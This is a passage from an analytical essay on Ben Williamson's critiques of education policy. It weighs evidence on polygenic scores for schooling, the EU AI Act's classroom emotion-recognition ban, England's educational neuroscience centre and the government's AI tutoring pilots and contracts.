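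Lawmakers gave two reasons for the ban, which correspond to two strands in Williamson's paper. The first is scientific. The Act's preamble cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The second is power, because students are poorly placed to refuse. *Teaching without emotions*, a post on a legal blog, argues that even the most accurate system would not solve the second problem. Power is therefore a firmer basis for objecting than metrological realism.

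The ban does not cover most of precision education, including the OECD's questionnaires, which do not rely on biometric data, and polygenic scores, which predict schooling rather than emotions. The Act places AI used to decide admissions or evaluate learning in a separate "high-risk" category, with duties such as documentation and human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and left the emotion ban in force, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* records.

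### Related work by other researchers

For the 2020 panel, Kevin Witzenberger attended a learning analytics conference and an education technology trade show to observe how the idea of the measurable student passes from researchers to vendors. He found that many of the researchers criticised how fast companies turned their ideas into products. Williamson's own contribution extended the genetic case by describing findings about genes and schooling as "bioinformatic policy objects", which people can use in political arguments that the scientists did not choose, including ones that revive old fears about eugenics.

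Mathias Decuypere offers a more systematic toolkit for studying what happens when data-producing technologies enter everyday education, with digital platforms as his worked example. In *Platform governance and education policy*, Nichols and Dixon-Román (2024) also discuss platforms, including those schools use for administration, teaching and messages to parents. These platforms are far less striking than a brainwave headset, but schools already depend on them.

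## Have genetics and AI come to shape education policy?

Genetics was the topic in the 2021 paper furthest from classroom use, but Williamson has kept returning to it. He has also followed the British government's plan to put AI tutors in English schools. Genetics has reached government mainly through reports and research funding, while AI tutoring already has suppliers, contracts and a deadline.

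### What polygenic scores can predict about a pupil

The best-known figures come from the Social Science Genetic Association Consortium, an international research group founded in 2011. It pools DNA data from more than 100 sources, the largest being UK Biobank and the consumer testing company 23andMe. It has published four studies of how long people stay in education.

| Year | People studied | Variance in years of schooling explained by the score |
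|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 126,500 | about 2% |
| 2016 | about 300,000 | 3.2% |
| 2018 | 1.1 million | 11–13% |
| 2022 | 3 million | 12–16% |

Variance measures how widely people differ. The 2018 study greatly improved on earlier studies. The 2022 study had nearly three times as many participants but predicted only slightly better.

These percentages also overstate the effect of a pupil's own DNA. Parents who pass on variants associated with long schooling tend to have had long schooling themselves, and they also provide the child's home. When Aysu Okbay and colleagues accounted for parents' scores in the 2022 study, about half the strength of the association remained. Variance explained depends on the square of that strength, so it falls to about a quarter of the original figure, or 3–4%.

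Even the full association is a weak guide to one child's schooling. If a score explains 13% of the variance, its correlation with schooling is √0.13, or about 0.36. For a pupil whose score is one standard deviation above average, which is higher than about 84% of people, the best prediction is that she will stay in education 0.36 standard deviations longer than average. But the spread in schooling among people with her score is still √(1 − 0.13), or 93%, of the spread across everyone. If both measures follow a bell curve, she has about a 65% chance of staying longer than the average person, compared with 50% for someone picked at random.

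In 2020, Tim Morris, Neil Davies and George Davey Smith tested whether DNA could be used to personalise education, using the genetic data and school records of about 3,500 British children. High and low achievers' genetic scores overlapped so much that the researchers could not predict individual results well. Parents' social and economic circumstances predicted achievement better than DNA did, and once the researchers knew a pupil's earlier results, the genetic score could not accurately predict later ones. The score and information about the parents are both available at birth, so early availability, which Robert Plomin could cite in the score's defence, is an advantage only over school results.

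Most of the data come from people of European ancestry, and the scores work less well for everyone else, which is a further problem for schools with mixed populations.

Williamson opened a September 2025 lecture, published by the National Education Policy Center, with the example of Nucleus Genomics, a company that sells predictions of this kind to prospective parents. It had launched a test that it said would let them choose an embryo with a high predicted IQ. Williamson called the marketing scientifically misleading and said it promised the most privileged people a way to improve their own gene pools. A couple choosing among their own embryos is comparing siblings, so the part of a score that reflects differences between families is useless to them. The test is a consumer product, though, and no education authority was involved in it.

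### How researchers built the science

In *Infrastructuring Educational Genomics* (2024), Williamson, Dimitra Kotouza, Martyn Pickersgill and Jessica Pykett examine how researchers came to produce these scores. They traced links between research centres and funders, collected more than 100 texts from 2005 to 2023, read the methods appendices of published studies and interviewed seven scientists. The interviews make their evidence stronger than documents alone would.

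They divide the field into three parts. "Associations" are the people and organisations, above all the consortium. Its staff negotiate access to data, make the datasets compatible and publish scores that other researchers then use. "Architectures" are the shared ideas, such as the "fourth law" of behaviour genetics. This law, proposed in 2015, holds that a typical behavioural trait is associated with very many variants, each with a tiny effect. Researchers cite it to justify ever larger samples. "Apparatuses" are the DNA chips, the analysis software and the biobanks, which store biological samples and information about the donors. Biobanks routinely ask donors about their education, which is one reason there is so much research on years of schooling.

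The paper's main finding is that the field favours correlation over causal biology. Researchers often call their search for associations "hypothesis-free" and can rarely explain how a variant would affect anyone's schooling. This description is fair, and many geneticists would accept it.

The claim that the design of the chips "locked in" the view that thousands of variants matter is overstated. A chip would detect a common variant with a large effect far more easily than thousands with tiny effects. Researchers looked for large effects and did not find them.

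A comparison within families can also show that DNA affects schooling without identifying the mechanism, because chance determines which variants each sibling inherits. That finding may still be of little help to a minister. In 1972 the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refused to send red-haired children to school. Genes for red hair would cause poor reading in that country, but the remedy would be to change the admissions rule.

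### The dispute over "genetic predispositions"

In 2026 the FFT Education Datalab, which analyses school data, published an article about a new study by researchers at University College London (UCL). The researchers used polygenic scores to identify disadvantaged young people with strong academic potential. They argued that debates about inequality usually cover income, schools and neighbourhoods but avoid genetics because it feels uncomfortable. There is a reasonable case for their method, since a poor child's test results may already reflect years without books or a quiet place to work, whereas the child's inherited genetic variants do not change after conception.

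Williamson's reply, also republished by the National Education Policy Center, acknowledges that the researchers were "very careful" to present genes as one influence among many, but objects to their describing a score as an estimate of a person's "genetic predisposition". The criminologist Callie Burt had already complained that researchers use such language even where other factors may far outweigh genetic ones. In a commentary published in the same month as the UCL study, the behavioural scientist Remy Furrer and the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer argued that a score is a risk estimate based on associations in a population, "not an internal predisposition waiting to be realized". Turkheimer went further in a blog post, writing that a polygenic score "measures nothing".

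The critics are right to object to the word "predisposition". If about half the association disappears once researchers account for parents, the word is misleading, because part of what it attributes to the pupil belongs to the family's circumstances. This is a particular problem in a study of disadvantage, which needs to separate the two. But "measures nothing" is too strong for a score that predicts schooling better than chance and keeps some of that power within families. Williamson also cites Turkheimer's view that direct genetic effects are near zero after a full accounting for social factors. The 3–4% implied by the 2022 study is small but not zero. The UCL researchers could drop "predisposition" and keep most of their study.

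Kathryn Paige Harden, a psychologist at the University of Texas, makes a better argument for using the scores. In *The Genetic Lottery* (2021) she says social scientists waste time and money by ignoring genetics. Children whose parents read to them may do well because of the reading, or because they inherited genetic variants that also made their parents keen readers. A researcher who adjusts for DNA has a better chance of telling whether a reading programme would help. This use doesn't require accurate predictions for individual children, so the failure of personalised education does not count against it. Many researchers in the field reject Plomin's proposals for schools but continue to use the scores this way.

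Bioethicists have tried to find common ground. The Hastings Center, an American research institute, brought geneticists and their critics together for a consensus report in 2023. The report discussed discrimination and the risk of distracting from other remedies. In Britain, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics ran a research programme on the opportunities and challenges of educational genomics.

Williamson and his colleagues call the second of the Hastings Center's worries "genetic distractionism", the risk that attention to genetics draws policy away from social remedies. The term appears in a paper by Williamson, Pykett and Kotouza, apparently *Polygenic scores as bio-social policy instruments* (2026), which describes four proposed uses of polygenic scores in education policy: tailoring teaching to individuals, screening children for extra help, judging whether policies are worth their cost,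 and forecasting the economic value of children's future skills. Screening carries the clearest risk of distraction, because a school could spend money on testing that it might have spent on teaching. To show that distraction is happening, Williamson and his colleagues would need a case where a government neglected something else because it funded genetics.

### Genetics and brain science in the English education department

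Influence on government varies in strength. Someone may urge a policy on ministers, officials may ask for advice, or a department may pay for research. Decisions that schools have to follow are much rarer.

In England, genetics has reached policy advice and research funding, but Williamson does not identify a decision to introduce genetic screening in schools. A 2021 report for the Early Intervention Foundation, part of a government-backed network of evidence centres, suggested that children likely to struggle at school could increasingly be identified at birth. In a 2022 review, the Government Office for Science saw potential for genetics to inform better interventions. In 2024, the Department for Education published a "futures report" on genomics, which helps officials prepare for what might happen but does not commit anyone to testing children.

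In May 2026 the department then awarded £3 million to a group led by UCL and Birkbeck, University of London, for the Educational Neuroscience Policy Research Centre. Samantha Booth of Schools Week, an education newspaper, reported that ministers wanted the centre to help officials understand how brain development, mental health and special needs affect teaching and policy. According to Birkbeck, the agreed questions include how "cognitive and biological factors" could help identify special educational needs earlier, and how AI affects learning at home and at school. The University of East Anglia will study AI's influence on children's cognitive, social and emotional development. Times Higher Education's *DfE unveils £6 million centres in ‘deliberate shift’ on research* quotes a remit to give ministers "rapid, reliable evidence when they need it most".

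Birkbeck's announcement does not mention genetics, although the University of Oxford lists genomics among the centre's fields. Williamson inferred from the members' publications that genetics would be a key area and that studies of "genetic predispositions" would probably feature. He was right about genetics. In an update to a later post, NEPC's *Neuroscience, Technology, and Translation in Education Policy and Practice*, he notes that the centre's new website lists "genetics and education" as one of five research strands, alongside special needs, early years, AI and workforce development. His prediction about predispositions is still a guess. At least one member has co-written work with the UCL group he criticises, but a strand on genetics could equally examine why the scores are a poor guide to individuals.

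Williamson's best evidence that scientists influenced the department concerns the neuroscientist Michael Thomas. Until 2025, Thomas directed the Centre for Educational Neuroscience, the older partnership between Birkbeck and UCL. In 2024 he and his co-authors called for investment in "infrastructure for translation", meaning ways to carry brain research into classrooms. He became the department's chief scientific adviser in 2026, and his former colleagues now lead the new centre. Williamson credits him with a significant role in creating the new centre. But the department issued the tender in late 2025, before Thomas took up the post, and Williamson cites no record of what Thomas did to secure the funding.

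Williamson also writes that the centre makes neuroscience the most authoritative scientific source for education decisions. That is hard to reconcile with FE News' *DfE Invests £6 Million in New Research Centres to Shape Education Policy*, which reports that the department funded an economics centre at the same time and that the two centres share £6 million. Williamson finds it encouraging that the department is supporting academic research, but he is concerned that it has chosen a narrow range of experts, and he asks why it picked neuroscience ahead of other disciplines. The centre gives a group of scientists money and regular access to officials, but ministers can still ignore their advice.

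### AI tutors in England

The government has gone further with AI tutoring. In a 2026 article that Downes summarised, Williamson describes three years of this policy as "experimental futuring", in which officials build a prototype of the future they expect, pilot it in schools and plan to spread a standard version across the country.

The official record fits this sequence fairly well. The Department for Education's *Contracts for Innovation* competition offered companies a share of £994,000 to develop AI tools for assessing pupils' progress and giving feedback. The department also ran a nine-month pilot in which schools and colleges tried education technology. In January 2026 it promised £23 million to expand the pilot into a four-year programme with more than 1,000 schools and colleges. FE Week could not establish how many had taken part in the original pilot.

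Ministers announced the tutoring plan the same month in *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*, defending it on grounds of fairness. At 16, one in four disadvantaged pupils achieves at least a grade 5 out of 9 in both English and maths, compared with more than half of other pupils. The ministers argued that one-to-one tutoring can add about five months' progress, but that richer families are much more likely to get it. They promised tools for schools by the end of 2027.

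The "five months" refers to tutoring in general. Experts told Lydia Chantler-Hicks of Schools Week that the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy". In January, the 450,000 was the number of pupils on free school meals in Years 9 to 11 whom the tools could reach, not a forecast of how many would benefit. By April the programme covered only Years 9 and 10, but the figure had not changed.

That month the government published *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, which offered up to eight organisations £300,000 each. The tools would cover English, maths, science and modern languages, and teachers would supervise their use in the trials. Companies had to follow the national curriculum, meet the department's safety standards and get parents' permission before training AI on pupils' work.

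The first eight winners, chosen in June, included Google. *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the company dropped out within weeks and that the consultancy PA Consulting took its place. The government implied that it and Google had not agreed terms. The other seven are Pearson, Eedi, ElevenLabs, Flint, Learn Anything, Medly AI and Zero Gravity. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* counts only the UK-based firms and adds that Pearson is working with Anthropic.

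The contracts support Williamson's claim about a national standard. According to *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026), a notice from the science and technology department (DSIT), the companies will help design a "high-quality, all-encompassing standard" for AI tutors. The contracts do not include supplying tutors to schools, which would need a separate purchase. The government will own the standard and share it with other companies, while each supplier keeps the rights to its own prototype. So the companies will help write rules that their own products may later have to meet.

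### Trials and public debate

There is a good case for testing AI tutors before schools buy them. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes how Miami-Dade's school system has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, while New York and Los Angeles have moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms. All three acted with little evidence about what helps pupils. Companies' own claims are a poor substitute for that evidence, as a government-funded pilot found most of them "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas, 2026, *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*).

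Trials can also reveal basic problems. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two American randomised trials in which nearly half the primary-age children left to work independently with an AI tutoring platform never used it, even though they had time set aside for it. Those who did averaged two to five minutes a week. Having a human tutor beside them raised this by only one to four minutes. A government that bought licences for 450,000 pupils without knowing this could waste a lot of money.

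Williamson objects that a plan running from prototype to pilot to national standard treats the main question as settled. In a passage that Downes quotes, he writes that AI in schools may be "a social and public problem deserving of wider democratic deliberation". A trial can show whether pupils learn more algebra with an AI tutor, but not whether the public wants children to spend more of their schooling with software. In written evidence to Parliament, Fabio Tollon and Michał Wieczorek argue that children learn to cooperate and handle conflict by working alongside other children, and that individual tutoring gives them less opportunity to do so.

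Elected ministers announced the plan, and the contract notices are public. But MPs on the Commons education committee questioned education technology researchers, including Rose Luckin and Neil Selwyn, on 7 July (House of Commons, 2026), about three weeks after the government chose its suppliers. Kenney (2026) reported in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* that private tutors were still asking for a say in June. Teachers are helping to design the tools, so they can influence how an AI tutor works but not whether schools should have one.

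The timetable strengthens Williamson's objection. Ministers set a date for making AI tutors available nationally before the trials began, although they later left themselves room to stop by saying that only "successful" tools would go national. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* schedules randomised trials of how AI affects learning for the spring and summer of 2027, the same year ministers want the tutors to be available. One trial, in up to 51 schools, will compare maths homework done with Gemini's guided learning mode to homework done with the usual support. Another will test pupils' recall of biology about three weeks after they learn it with or without AI. These trials use different tools from the government's programme, but their results could show whether the overall approach is sound, and they may come too late to affect the launch.

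For now, the tutoring programme only funds research, under conditions that bind the suppliers, and does not oblige any school to use an AI tutor. The government is also developing national benchmarks to test the underlying AI models before trials. According to the programme page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, these benchmarks are not yet meant to help schools choose products. In September, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the department that had awarded the contracts, which left the programme's future management uncertain.

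The Department for Education will run a separate certification scheme for education technology. In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Ed tech certification scheme* that ministers have said they may make participation a legal requirement if too few take part.
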